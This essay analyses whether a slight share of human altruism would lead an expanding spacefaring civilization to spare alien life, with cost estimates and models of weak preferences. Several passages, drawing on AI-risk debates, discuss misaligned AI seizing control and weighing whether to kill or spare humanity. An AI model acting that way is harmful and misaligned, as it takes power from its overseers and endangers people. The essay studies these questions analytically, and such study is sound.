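# Would a small share of human altruism be enough to spare alien life?

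## The argument and what "sparing" means

Human civilization may one day settle other star systems, and some of those systems may already hold life. Suppose robotic ships from the nearest human settlement arrive in such a system to build factories and power plants, and find fields, harbours and small towns on the second planet. The inhabitants cannot see the ships and have no way to stop them, so they have no influence on what happens next. The builders could take the planet apart for its metals, or surround the star with solar collectors and leave the towns in the dark. They could also work around the planet and keep going.

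Destroying them would not take any ill will. *Would contact with extraterrestrials benefit or harm humanity?* (2011), a scenario analysis, raises the possibility that fast-expanding civilizations tend to destroy others in the course of growing, much as humanity has already wiped out many species on Earth. Yet there is a fairly simple argument that the towns would survive, even if humans turn out to care about aliens only slightly. It has six premises:

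1. The resources that humanity could one day command are astronomically large.
2. Leaving alien life alone costs a tiny fraction of them.
3. Weak concern for others is enough to make an agent pay a tiny fraction.
4. Humans have at least that much concern.
5. The concern favours leaving aliens alone, and not changing or replacing them.
6. Collective decisions carry the concern out.

If all six hold, a humanity in control of its own future will spare the alien life it meets. Sparing that life means letting it continue to exist and keep something. This is a prediction about what humans would do, not a claim about what they owe aliens. Someone who thinks humans owe aliens far more than one planet can still accept every step.

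The first two premises are about size. If humanity's holdings are large enough, the builders give up almost nothing by going around the towns. Premises 3 and 4 are about motives. Some level of concern must be enough for an agent to accept that small loss, and humans must have more than that. Premise 5 is needed because people can show concern in ways other than leaving someone alone. People who cared about the townsfolk might want to cure their diseases, reform their politics, or replace them with happier beings. Since no single person will own the future, premise 6 has to link what many people each want a little to what the whole civilization does.

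The argument also assumes that the expansion would follow human wishes. AI systems far more capable than people would presumably build the ships. If a misaligned AI, meaning one with goals its makers didn't intend, were running the settlement of the galaxy, the amount of concern among humans would make no difference to the towns.

### Where the argument comes from

The reasoning grew out of a 2023 exchange on LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of the debate about AI risk. The exchange began with *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Soares writes that people have selfish desires, such as a taste for vanilla ice cream, and inclusive ones, such as the wish for alien minds to enjoy getting what they want. He argues that the inclusive desires are human values too, and that an AI will not come to share them merely because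 they are broad.

Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, did not dispute that claim in his comment under the post. He objected to what he took it to imply, that a powerful AI would care so little about humans that it would kill them all and use their atoms. He pointed out that humans, the only intelligent species anyone has observed, do care a little about creatures too weak to resist them. People may like how cows look, but they also care whether actual cows get what those cows want. They kill cows for some real gain, but would not do so for an arbitrarily small one. Christiano thought it safe to say that humanity would collectively spend well over a millionth of its resources on protecting the preferences of whatever weak agents exist, with only a small part of that going to cows.

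A weak agent here is a being that has preferences but lacks the power to defend them against whoever decides its fate. The townsfolk on the second planet are weak agents. Christiano used "kindness" to mean the willingness to spend some share of one's resources on helping such beings get what they want, though he conceded that it was not a great term. Soares preferred "pseudokindness" because he thought the everyday word had too many other associations.

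The everyday word "kindness" can mislead in at least two ways. In ordinary speech, a kind person makes sacrifices, but Christiano meant concern just strong enough to prompt a trivial effort. He also meant kindness toward agents that already exist. Filling a galaxy with newly made happy creatures may be generous, but it is not kindness in this sense because it does nothing for the creatures already living there.

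He offered three rough measures of an agent's kindness: the share of its resources it would give to weak agents, the weight it puts on helping them relative to its other preferences, and, if the agent is pictured as an economy of smaller agents with their own aims, the fraction of those that are kind. These measures can disagree, because an agent could give some weight to the preferences of others and still devote no resources to them. Premise 3 has to rule that out for cases where helping would take few resources.

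Most of the exchange was about AI and humans. Soares had argued in another post, *But why would the AI kill us?*, that an AI truly indifferent to sentient life would destroy all sentient life that came from Earth. Christiano doubted that the indifference would be so complete. Aliens served as a test case that put humans in the AI's place, with a weaker species at their mercy, so the two could ask what a mind they knew something about would do. In one reply Christiano imagined members of such a species talking before the humans arrive. One reasons that humans gain nothing from murder and care a tiny bit about being nice, so perhaps they will leave the species a trillionth of the universe's resources and not interfere. Another is sure that the humans will have strong opinions about what alien society should look like, and will impose a transformation about as bad as being murdered.

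The first of Christiano's imagined aliens relies on premises 1 to 4, and the second denies premise 5, though he did not lay his reasoning out in six steps.

### What humanity could reach

The resources in premise 1 are those of the reachable universe, meaning the galaxies that a civilization starting now could still get to. Because space is expanding, even a ship travelling at almost the speed of light would never catch up with galaxies beyond a certain distance. Other civilizations could set a nearer limit by getting to some of the galaxies first. In a footnote to his post, Soares supposes that life from Earth will have a sphere of influence of roughly a billion light years, with distant aliens perhaps in charge of what lies outside it.

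Within that region, stars emit much of the readily usable energy as light. A Dyson shell is a set of collectors around a star that together catch nearly all of its output. The shell can kill the towns without anyone landing, because their planet will freeze if the collectors take its sunlight. Leaving a planet alone therefore requires a gap in the shell that lets sunlight reach it.

### Three kinds of alien life

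The towns are easy to picture but probably not typical. *Space ethics to test directed panspermia* (2014), a paper on deliberately seeding other planets with life, notes that the norms for treating extraterrestrial life depend on the ethical system one accepts and on whether the life is microbial, sentient or intelligent. The same division into microbes, biospheres with animals, and civilizations matters for the six premises, because concern for each rests on different grounds.

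Civilizations fit Christiano's idea of kindness best, because their members have preferences about their own future and can in principle state them. Animals have preferences about food, pain and danger, but presumably not about who owns their star. It is also unclear what one would be sparing in their case. *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* (2023) borrows a distinction from environmental ethics between zoocentric views, which place intrinsic value in animals, and biocentric views, which place it in the biosphere. A zoocentrist might want to intervene against predators in a forest that a biocentrist would want to continue as it is.

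Microbes have no preferences in any ordinary sense, so kindness towards weak agents does not cover them, and a reason to spare them has to come from elsewhere. One commenter under Soares's post did profess a moral obligation to bacteria. *Ethical Exploration and the Role of Planetary Protection in Disrupting Colonial Practices* (2020) argues that microbes on other worlds deserve moral consideration beyond their scientific interest, and that intelligence is the wrong framework for discussing the matter. That seems to be a minority position. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026), which briefly surveys the ethics of extraterrestrial life, reports that the majority view gives intrinsic moral status only to sentient beings, although many writers also urge erring on the side of caution.

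The three kinds can be stages in the history of a single planet. Earth had life for about three billion years before it had animals, and it has had towns for less than ten thousand years. *Avoiding Intellectual Stagnation* (2015), an essay on the intellectual benefits of interstellar travel, asks at what point in Earth's past, if any, it would have become wrong for an alien civilization to colonize it. A rule that protected only civilizations would have allowed colonization at almost any time in that past.

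Timing also affects which kind of life the ships are likely to meet. *Colonialism in space*, a LessWrong post about how expanding civilizations treat inhabited systems, estimates that an AI travelling at a twentieth of the speed of light could colonize the whole Milky Way in at most ten million years. The period over which sapient life might arise in one of its systems is at least three hundred times longer. Because the expansion is so short by comparison, most of the living planets it reaches will not have towns yet. The post still gives a planet that might produce sapient life some right to its own system. A commenter instead draws the line at complex multicellular life, and imagines explorers who preserve every system that has it and use up all the others.

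### Levels of sparing

A civilization can spare aliens to different degrees. It could keep a few thousand of them in an enclosure, or it could leave them a cluster of galaxies. Either way the aliens stay alive and have something of their own, but the civilization gives up far more in the second case.

| Level | What the aliens keep | What the expanding civilization gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Survival in storage or shelter | Their existence, as stored samples or recorded minds, or as a population in an artificial habitat | The space and energy for the store or habitat |
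| The home planet with its light | The planet and the sunlight that falls on it | The planet's matter and a gap in the Dyson shell |
| The home star system | The star, the other planets, the asteroids | One star and everything that orbits it |
| Room to expand | Stars or galaxies they might have settled later | Anything from a few stars to many galaxies |
| Freedom from interference | Control over their own development | The chance to teach, rescue, reform or alter them |

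Storage is at the edge of what "sparing" can mean. If the builders scan and record the townsfolk and then dismantle the planet, many people would call that killing them. Keeping a living remnant raises a milder version of the same doubt. *Against the Empire* (2008), a paper critical of interstellar colonization, observes that even where settlers preserve local species in isolated places, they irreparably destroy the wholeness of the habitat.

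*Colonialism in space* treats the aliens' home star system as the unit to be spared. Its good explorers set up outposts that use a tiny amount of material and protect the system, while its evil explorers take most of the system's material. The post identifies no option between these, but sparing only the home planet and the starlight that reaches it seems to be one. The builders would take the asteroids, the outer planets and nearly all the starlight, and the planet's towns would go on as before, at least until their inhabitants wanted to leave.

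Room to expand is harder to define because the aliens do not yet occupy it. *Against the Empire* treats it as aggression to take over resources that another intelligent species controls. This principle protects the aliens' towns and any mines on their moon, but gives little guidance about a neighbouring star. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, considers a similar problem between humans and AIs with different values. He points out that distant galaxies are not in any meaningful sense "ours", and compares a contest for them to two countries racing to settle uninhabited land, which he considers different from invading someone's home. He admits that the boundaries of a home are hard to draw, and asks whether wild animals have rights to their territory.

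Freedom from interference is separate from how much matter and energy a civilization has. A civilization could keep its whole star system while humans interfere in its politics, or it could have only a small habitat that nobody ever enters. For microbes, contamination alone can count as interference. *Against the Empire* recounts that NASA changed the final course of its Galileo spacecraft to avoid even a remote chance of carrying Earth organisms to a hypothetical ecosystem on Jupiter's moon Europa.

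For civilizations, the difficulty is that leaving them alone can conflict with helping them. Carlsmith imagines someone who wakes up among peaceful aliens who use all their resources to make paperclips, and who feel no suffering and little happiness. He thinks this person should mostly leave them alone. But his idea of being nice to agents with different values also includes helping them on their own terms when this takes few resources, and he accepts that preventing great suffering can justify crossing a boundary that should otherwise be respected. A civilization struck by plague, for example, might well prefer help to being left alone.

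## What it would cost to leave alien life alone

Premises 1 and 2 depend on what share of its resources humanity would give up by sparing the aliens it meets. That share is f = c/R, where R is all the resources humanity could one day command and c is the amount it gives up. The argument works only if f is tiny. For some kinds of sparing f is extremely small, but for others it is a tenth of the total or even all of it. How common life is affects f more than how big the universe is.

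### What a civilization could reach

In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), Toby Ord, then a philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, calculates how far something leaving Earth today at the speed of light could ever get. He finds that the reachable universe is a sphere with a radius of 16.5 billion light-years, measured in today's distances. He estimates that it contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those observable from Earth, and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars.

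Ships are slower than light, and the volume they can reach shrinks with the cube of their speed. A fleet travelling at a tenth of light speed would reach only a thousandth of the matter that light could reach. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked through designs for small self-copying probes and estimated that the probes could reach 116 million galaxies if launched at 50% of light speed, 762 million at 80%, and 4.1 billion at 99%. The last number is well below Ord's 20 billion, partly because Armstrong and Sandberg count only bright galaxies and partly because even a fast probe slows as space expands.

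It is also unclear how much of the matter anyone could use. About 98% of it is either dark matter, which nobody knows how to handle, or thin gas between the galaxies. Ord's limits also assume that dark energy, which drives the expansion, keeps a constant density. If it behaves very differently, the limits may not hold. So R is uncertain by several powers of ten.

This does little damage to an argument about ratios. Suppose one star in a million has life around it wherever the ships go. If the reachable region were half as large, humanity would get half as many stars but would also have half as many inhabited systems to leave alone, so f would stay the same. As long as life is spread evenly, f depends on the share of systems with life and how much the aliens keep in each. A vast universe makes f small only when the number of beings to spare is fixed, for instance if the universe contains exactly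 one inhabited planet. Premise 1 therefore supports the argument less than it seems to.

### From a planet's light to a galaxy

The smallest sacrifice that would leave the aliens' towns standing is the sunlight that falls on their planet. Seen from the star, a planet is a disk with area πr², where r is its radius. At the planet's distance d, the star's light is spread over a sphere with area 4πd², so the planet receives a fraction r²/4d² of it. For Earth, this is about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one part in 2.2 billion.

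Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) uses this figure in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. He points out that the same share of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion would be about $77, and that Arnault will not send you $77 merely because he can afford it. Yudkowsky is objecting to skipping premise 3, and he doesn't dispute the figure.

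One part in 2.2 billion is a minimum. The star looks like a disk from the planet, so collectors between the two would have to leave a gap wide enough to show all of it. If the collectors orbit at Mercury's distance from the Sun and the planet is at Earth's, the gap covers roughly one part in 70,000 of the shell. Most of the light passing through the gap would miss the planet and be lost unless more collectors sat further out. The collectors also move, so they would have to turn edge-on whenever they crossed the line of sight. None of this changes the conclusion, but a careless builder could easily lose thousands of times more light than the minimum.

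The builders would also give up the planet's own matter, but this is a small loss. Earth, for example, has about three millionths of the Sun's mass. The builders would hardly need that matter, since Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that half the material in Mercury, a much smaller planet, would be enough to surround the Sun with mirrors half a millimetre thick.

The table gives f for three guesses about how common inhabited systems are and four levels of sparing. It assumes 10¹¹ stars per galaxy, a round number that fits Ord's totals, and treats all systems as equally valuable. In the third column of f values, each inhabited system is left a sphere 100 light-years in radius, which would contain roughly 15,000 stars in the Sun's neighbourhood.

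| Inhabited systems | The planet's light | The whole star system | A sphere of 100 light-years | The galaxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per thousand galaxies | 5 × 10⁻²⁴ | 10⁻¹⁴ | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.001 |
| One per galaxy | 5 × 10⁻²¹ | 10⁻¹¹ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | everything |
| One star in ten | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.1 | everything | everything |

If one star in ten has life around it, leaving every inhabited system alone would mean giving up a tenth of all resources, which is more than a weak preference would justify. Leaving the inhabited planets only the light that reaches them would take about one part in 20 billion, and leaving their matter as well would bring the total to about three parts in ten million. Even if every star had life around it, sparing the planets would take only a tiny share of all resources.

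How much the builders would give up to leave alien life room to expand depends on how common that life is and how large each reserve is. If there is one inhabited system per galaxy, a 100-light-year reserve for each would take up less than a millionth of the available room, but reserving a whole galaxy for each would leave the builders with nothing. If one star in ten has life, even the 100-light-year reserves would overlap and cover every star.

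Keeping aliens alive in a shelter would take even less energy than leaving their planet its sunlight. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so keeping all of humanity alive would take 800 billion watts, or about two parts in 10¹⁵ of the Sun's output.

### How common life is

Nobody knows which row of the table is right. As of 2026, Earth is still the only place where anyone has confirmed life.

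Life's early start on Earth is weak evidence for the bottom row. Life appeared within roughly 400 million years of the planet becoming habitable, which may suggest that it starts easily everywhere, but *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) gives a reason to discount this. In its model, a planet has to pass several "hard steps" to produce a civilization, each of which would normally take much longer than the planet stays habitable. Almost no planets complete them all. On the few that do, the steps will on average have taken about equally long, however improbable each one was. Observers on those planets will therefore tend to find that life began fairly early, even if its origin was very unlikely.

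There is more evidence about how common civilizations are. Armstrong and Sandberg note that if even one world in a billion developed intelligence, the Milky Way would have hundreds of intelligent species. They also calculate that a civilization with a two-billion-year head start and probes moving at half the speed of light could already have reached Earth from any of about 2.6 million galaxies, yet there is no sign that any did. According to a SciTechDaily article on their paper, if intelligent life is rare, it must be much rarer than one civilization per galaxy. The alternative is that civilizations are common but practically none of them expand.

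Civilizations might also spread without being conspicuous. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) reports that searches have found no strong evidence of anyone using energy on the scale of a galaxy, and takes this to support the view that civilizations that do so are rare or absent. But it also argues that machines could spread quietly without capturing a galaxy's starlight, and the searches wouldn't rule that out.

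So for towns, the top row is a better guess than the others, and the true figure may be lower still. For microbes, any row is possible. This helps the argument, because the row where sparing whole systems means giving up a lot is plausible mainly for microbes, which have no use for a whole system. At most they would keep a planet, and sparing one means giving up little in every row. The builders also might not count a living planet as a loss. Ord suggests that a civilization that had meant to bring life to a barren universe might turn to exploration and stewardship if it found the universe already full of simple life.

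### When the builders want the star

In the table's first column, starlight is the resource of value. The builders collect all of it except the one part in 2.2 billion that the towns keep. But a star also contains nearly all the matter in its system, more than 99% in the Sun's case, and builders who want that matter can't take it without depriving the towns of their sun.

They may well want it, because burning a star wastes most of the energy it could provide. According to Ord, stars will release less than 0.1% of their mass as light. Matter that spirals into a black hole gives off 5.7% of its mass as light, at least 57 times as much. If a civilization can feed stars to black holes, then letting a star shine on a planet seems to forfeit over 98% of the energy it could get from that star. The figure in the first column then rises to nearly the figure in the second. With life around one star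 in ten, f goes from one part in 20 billion to almost a tenth.

A civilization willing to wait could still get most of a star's usable energy, because a burned-out star keeps nearly all of its mass. If the civilization catches none of the light but later recovers all the matter, including whatever the dying star throws off, it loses only the light. The light accounts for at most 0.1% of the star's mass, out of the roughly 5.8% that the civilization could have extracted as energy, so the loss is under 2% of the star's usable energy. Even if one star in ten had life, leaving all of those stars to burn undisturbed would mean giving up under 0.2% of the total energy, and much less if the civilization collected the light that misses the inhabited planets.

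An advanced civilization has reasons to wait. Erasing a bit of information takes less energy at lower temperatures, and the universe is getting colder. Ord describes how a civilization might therefore compute far more by saving its fuel for hundreds of billions of years, though he cites work that questions the idea and adds that it may be impossible to build hardware that works at such low temperatures. If the builders urgently need matter, they give up a lot by sparing the towns' sun, but if they have trillions of years ahead of them, they are only postponing its use.

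As a middle course, the builders could remove the star and light the planet with a lamp, which would need no more power than the sunlight it replaced. They would also have to keep the planet in place or move it, since it would no longer have a star to orbit. The towns' inhabitants might survive this without noticing, but it is doubtful whether this counts as leaving them alone.

### Going around and starting out

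Sparing a system might also slow the expansion. According to Ord, the reachable universe loses about one part in 5 billion of its volume each year. Waiting a million years would put about 0.02% of the galaxies out of reach, waiting 100 million years about 2%, and waiting a billion years about 20%. Even one year's delay would lose three galaxies, which is a tiny proportion of the total but a huge absolute loss, a point Ord credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with making vividly in 2003. Ord concludes that waiting a year would be worthwhile if it improved the speed of the ships, or the chance of success, by one part in 5 billion.

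Leaving an inhabited system alone would hardly delay ships that are already travelling, because, Armstrong and Sandberg argue, they won't have to stop for fuel at every star on the way. Between galaxies, a probe that can coast for a million years can coast for a billion, so reaching a distant target takes no more equipment than reaching a near one. Armstrong and Sandberg propose launching at every reachable galaxy more or less at once, from collectors around a single star, and calculate that about six hours of the Sun's output would be enough. On arrival, each probe would build more probes and send them directly to the other stars of its galaxy. Probes would reach nearly every star within two or three generations.

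With this kind of expansion, probes don't need to pass through any particular system to reach the others. If a probe finds harbours and towns, it can go to the next star. Even if this took a century, happened in every galaxy, and delayed everything that came later, the total loss would be only one part in 50 million.

The builders also have to find out whether anything lives there, and microbes under a kilometre of ice are harder to see than towns. If examining each planet for ten years before taking it apart set back the whole expansion by ten years, the loss would be one part in 500 million. The searches could run at the same time in different systems, so the delays wouldn't add up.

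A power that begins on an inhabited planet gives up far more by sparing its neighbours than one that meets alien life while expanding through space. It has no other stars to use yet, and every factory it builds takes up land and gives off heat where someone is living. Holding back slows its growth, and because that growth is exponential, an early delay pushes back everything that follows. A century's delay at the start loses about one part in 50 million of the reachable universe, or 300 galaxies. Skipping one system during the expansion loses one star out of some 2 × 10²¹. The first loss is about 40 trillion times the size of the second.

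Both are still small fractions. The power at home may not need to wait a century, because other material is close by. In Armstrong and Sandberg's scenario, automated mining starts with one square kilometre of solar panels and dismantles Mercury in about 31 years, removing most of the mass in the last four. Still, if humans are the builders, they have the easier of the two positions, because they meet aliens after leaving home, with plenty of other places to go.

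### Aliens who want to grow

The discussion so far has assumed that alien civilizations don't grow. If they are anything like human ones, they will. If the inhabitants begin by using all the sunlight that reaches their planet, and their demand for energy grows by 1% a year, they would need the whole output of their star after about 2,200 years. Less than a thousand years later, they would need the output of all 15,000 stars in a 100-light-year reserve. At that rate, their descendants would eventually outgrow any fixed reserve, however generous it seemed when the builders set it aside.

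Not every civilization has to grow like this, but a few groups that want to leave may be enough to make one expand. Hanson and colleagues point out that species, cultures and organizations on Earth have tended to move into new territory whenever they could, and that selection favours those that do, whatever the motives of individuals.

The same paper contains the best-known attempt to estimate how much room expanding civilizations would have. It calls them "grabby" aliens and defines them as civilizations that spread at a common speed, visibly change the regions they control, and last until another such civilization displaces them. The model has three unknowns, each estimated from something people can already observe.

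The number of hard steps is estimated from the history of life on Earth. With n hard steps, the chance that a civilization has appeared by time t rises in proportion to tⁿ. The middle estimate is n = 6, so doubling the time available multiplies the chance by 64. Most civilizations should then appear late in the history of the universe, on planets around small stars that burn far longer than the Sun, which makes humans look strangely early. Hanson and colleagues explain this by arguing that expanding civilizations will soon fill the universe, so anyone who sees an empty sky has to appear before then.

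The estimate of how often such civilizations arise is based on today's date, assuming that humanity's place in time is typical of them. The estimate of their speed is based on the fact that we can't see any. If they expanded slowly, we would see the huge regions they had altered, whereas the light from very fast ones would reach us only shortly before they did. Grabby civilizations are therefore inferred to travel at more than half the speed of light.

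With these inputs, the model estimates that grabby civilizations already control 40–50% of the universe. Each would end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and humanity's descendants could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. These estimates rest on little evidence, mainly the current date and the absence of visible alien civilizations. The model's authors describe it as plausibly oversimplified, and *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* rejects the assumption that expansion must be visible. I would treat the results as a worked example of how the universe might be divided, not as a forecast.

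If it is roughly right, R is much smaller than the whole reachable universe, because other civilizations will hold most of it. As explained above, that barely changes f for planets and star systems, but it matters more for large gifts. Giving up one galaxy out of 20 billion would be negligible, while giving up one out of 100,000 would take a hundred-thousandth of everything humanity will ever have.

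The aliens at the borders would be about as powerful as humanity. The outcome there would depend more on strength and bargaining than on anyone's concern for the weak, and Hanson and colleagues leave open whether such neighbours would fight or keep peaceful borders. A young civilization inside a region that humans have already reached is a different case. Hanson and colleagues' model allows for such civilizations to arise, but it doesn't count them as grabby or predict what happens to them.

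There may not be many alien civilizations to leave alone. On Hanson and colleagues' middle estimate, there would have to be more than 10,000 civilizations that never expand for each one that does before we should expect even one other civilization to have existed in the Milky Way's past. To expect one that is active now, the ratio would have to be more than ten million to one, assuming that a civilization lasts a million years.

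Where young civilizations do exist, it is hard to say how much room would count as leaving them alone. If humans had never come, a civilization might have stayed on its planet forever, or its descendants might have settled a million galaxies. If sparing it means preserving that second possibility, the sacrifice is no longer trivial. If humanity's region contains one such civilization and the two split the region evenly, f is a half. With nine such civilizations and equal shares, humanity keeps a tenth.

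We can't determine from physics who has a claim to an empty galaxy. Carlsmith's view of distant galaxies suggests that the builders could take it without invading anyone's home, but they would still be deciding how far the towns can ever expand. Premise 2 holds for what the aliens already have and modest room around it, but fails for everything they might one day have reached.

### The case for striking first

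The people in the towns can't hurt the ships today, but as the towns grow, their descendants might. Armstrong and Sandberg think that a technological civilization needs very little time, by cosmic standards, to become capable of launching a mass expansion. An established power could therefore reason that it should destroy every young civilization it finds while doing so is easy. If it waits, they have time to grow, and it may be unable to undo the mistake.

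How threatening the towns could become depends on how much energy they keep, but limiting them to the light that falls on their planet wouldn't be enough to keep them at home. With the full output of their star, they could launch probes at every reachable galaxy in the six hours that Armstrong and Sandberg calculate. With only their planet's sunlight, the same launch would take about 1.5 million years. But they would need only one probe, because it could start copying itself once it reached a free star. Launching a 15-tonne probe at 80% of light speed would take about eight hours of the planet's sunlight, or 1% of it for about a month.

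Humans who left a young civilization alone in a distant galaxy they weren't using might get almost no warning if it became a threat. Ord shows that a civilization expanding at half the speed of light would seem, to someone in its path, to approach at the full speed of light. As its real speed gets closer to that of light, the time between first seeing it and meeting it shrinks towards zero.

But this is only an argument against ignoring the towns, and the builders could watch them instead of killing them. A guard using a billionth of the star's output would have about twice the power that the whole planet gets from the star, and more than 30,000 times what humanity uses today. Putting such a guard in every inhabited system would roughly triple the first column of the table, which would still be negligible. The guard would already be at the system, so the warning problem wouldn't arise. A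 civilization with one planet would also be surrounded by stars that humans had held for thousands or millions of years.

The guard could still fail, and even a very small risk of that can easily outweigh all the sunlight given up. Suppose that sparing alien life creates a one-in-a-million chance that humanity eventually loses 1% of what it has. The expected loss is one part in 100 million. With one inhabited system per galaxy, leaving light for all of them gives up 5 parts in 10²¹, so in this example the expected loss from the risk is about two trillion times larger than the loss of light. Showing that humanity would lose almost nothing by sparing alien life therefore requires showing that containment is nearly perfect, which calculations about sunlight can't do. The risk from microbes and animals is presumably negligible for a very long time, but the risk from a civilization probably accounts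 for most of the expected loss from sparing it.

The builders can reduce the risk by restricting the towns more tightly. They could shoot down anything that leaves the planet, forbid certain machines, or stop research that might lead to them. Each measure protects humanity's share by limiting the aliens' freedom. The towns would survive, with their fields and sunlight, but their inhabitants could never leave and might not be free to decide what to build at home.

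## When weak concern turns into spending

Premise 3 holds that weak concern for others is enough to make an agent give up a tiny fraction of its resources. This needs defending, because the fraction is small relative to an enormous total, while the concern may be weak in some other sense. Someone might care a little about the towns and still be unwilling to give up the small share of her resources needed to leave them alone. People care slightly about plenty of things they never spend a cent on, and it isn't clear that they would start if they were richer.

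Suppose one person owns all the ships and decides alone. She controls R stars, and sparing the towns would mean giving up c of them, a share f = c/R. Whether she accepts this loss depends on how her concern for the towns combines with her other goals.

### Four ways of caring a little

Perhaps she divides her R stars into two budgets, x for her own projects and y for other beings, and picks the split that makes (1 − s) ln x + s ln y as large as possible. The logarithms mean that every doubling of a budget adds the same amount of value, so each further star is worth less to her than the one before. At the best split she can't gain by moving a star from one budget to the other, so the last star must be worth the same in both: (1 − s)/x = s/y. Since x + y = R, this gives y = sR. She therefore spends the share s on others however many stars she has, which is enough to spare the towns whenever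 s is greater than f.

Premise 3 works well here, but the formula assumes much of the result. Because ln y falls without limit as y approaches zero, an owner with these preferences would always give something. The share s also has to pay for everything she does for other beings, so the towns compete for it with hospitals, forests and whatever else she would like to help.

Now suppose that stars have linear returns for her, so the ten-billionth is worth as much as the tenth, perhaps because she wants as many happy people as possible, or as many statues of herself. She also puts a fixed value b on the towns' survival, measured in stars. Taking their system gives her R, while sparing it gives her R − c + b, so she spares the towns only if b is greater than c. This condition doesn't depend on R, so vast wealth doesn't make her more willing to spare them. An owner who thinks the towns are worth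 half a star won't give up a whole one for them, whether she has ten stars or 10²¹.

Suppose the owner still places a fixed value b on sparing the towns, but has logarithmic returns on her own projects. Sparing the towns lowers the value of those projects from ln R to ln(R − c). The loss is −ln(1 − f), almost exactly f when f is small, and she spares the towns if b exceeds this loss. Wealth now helps, because each doubling of R halves f, so any b above zero is eventually enough. But b is in different units. For the linear owner, it was a number of stars, whereas for the logarithmic owner, a b of one billionth means that she would give up a billionth of whatever she has.

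The logarithmic owner and the owner who keeps budgets have nearly the same threshold when there is one inhabited world, but their thresholds differ when there are many. Doubling the number of inhabited worlds doubles the resources either owner must give up to spare them all. The budget stays at sR, while the logarithmic owner gains another b from every world she spares.

Finally, the owner may have a side constraint, such as a rule against killing. She doesn't ask whether the star is worth more than the towns, just as most people who want groceries never weigh them against the shopkeeper's life. Few people would keep such a rule no matter what they had to give up, so suppose she spares the towns only when c is below some limit K. If K is a fixed number of stars, R doesn't matter. If K is a share of her wealth, she will give up more stars to keep the rule as she gets richer. This behavior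 need not mean that she is confused about values. *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, points out that a moral view can put a value on every outcome without always recommending the best one. But a rule against killing protects only what the towns need to survive, not the empty stars around them.

So far c has been a fixed number of stars. But a delay to the whole expansion loses a fixed fraction f of everything, so c grows in proportion to R. The linear owner's condition becomes b > fR. The richer she is, the more stars she loses with each year of delay, while the value she puts on the towns stays the same, so wealth makes it harder for her to spare them. For the budget-keeper and the logarithmic owner, more wealth makes no difference in this case.

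### An example in stars

Suppose R, the number of stars within reach, is 2 × 10²¹, and only one planet among them has towns on it. An owner who gives others a billionth of her budget will give up as many as 2 × 10¹² stars to spare the towns. The limit is the same here if she instead has logarithmic returns and a b of one billionth. The linear owner values the towns at 100 stars. A third owner won't kill the inhabitants unless sparing them would mean losing more than a galaxy.

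| What the owner gives up | Cost in stars | Pays up to a billionth | Linear, b = 100 stars | Rule against killing, limit of one galaxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The planet's light | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | pays | pays | pays |
| The whole star | 1 | pays | pays | pays if taking it would kill |
| A sphere of 100 light-years | 15,000 | pays | refuses | the rule does not apply |
| One year's delay to the whole expansion | 4 × 10¹¹ | pays | refuses | refuses |

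The linear owner would leave the planet alone even if she valued the towns at a billionth of a star, because a planet catches so little of its star's light. Linear returns therefore don't threaten the towns if sparing them only means going around the planet, but they do if it takes time. She values the towns at 100 stars, so she would wait about eight thousandths of a second to spare them, while the owner who would give up as much as a billionth of her resources would wait five years.

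If the universe held a thousand times as many stars, the first three losses in the table would be the same, but the year's delay would mean losing 4 × 10¹⁴ stars. The linear owner would wait only eight millionths of a second, while the other owner would still wait five years.

### Peaches and apples

People have argued about this step mainly in connection with AI. In September 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, an AI risk researcher, published Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which estimates how many people would die if misaligned AIs seized control. He argues that keeping humans alive would delay the AIs' industrial growth by probably less than a month, which would reduce the resources they eventually hold by well under a billionth. Depending on exactly what the AIs want, "extremely small amounts of motivation" could then be enough for them to spare humans.

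A commenter thought it was a fallacy to assume that an agent that cares slightly about something will spend a small share of its resources on it. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at $0.05 always buys peaches, rather than buying apples 1% of the time. Even if she liked some variety, she might be content with her five favourite fruits and never get to apples, which rank tenth. Similarly, if preserving Earth meant giving up one galaxy, it wouldn't matter that the galaxy is only a billionth of the total, because it still holds a hundred billion stars that the AI could use for something it prefers. On this view, small motives have no effect by default unless some further condition holds, such as strongly diminishing returns on everything else the AI wants.

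Greenblatt replied that by slight caring he meant a willingness to give up something like a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources when the actual decision comes. He wasn't assuming diminishing returns or a taste for variety. He would call the attitude to apples a slight preference, and agreed that the size of the universe could swamp a preference like that. He predicted a kind of caring in which an agent gives up its tiny share however large the total turns out to be. The commenter accepted that this describes some human behaviour, and also minds that work like a parliament of competing parts, but thought it a bad fit for the agents that reinforcement learning (training by reward) would typically produce.

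The commenter is right about the logic. A weak preference doesn't guarantee even a small budget, and in the linear case it may lead to no spending at all. But the fruit example leaves out price. A peach and an apple cost about the same and satisfy the same hunger. If apples were so small that a billion fitted into the space of one peach, the shopper would lose almost nothing by taking one, so a liking worth five cents to her would be reason enough. Giving up the planet's light is like taking one of those tiny apples, while giving up a galaxy or accepting a year's delay is more like taking an ordinary one.

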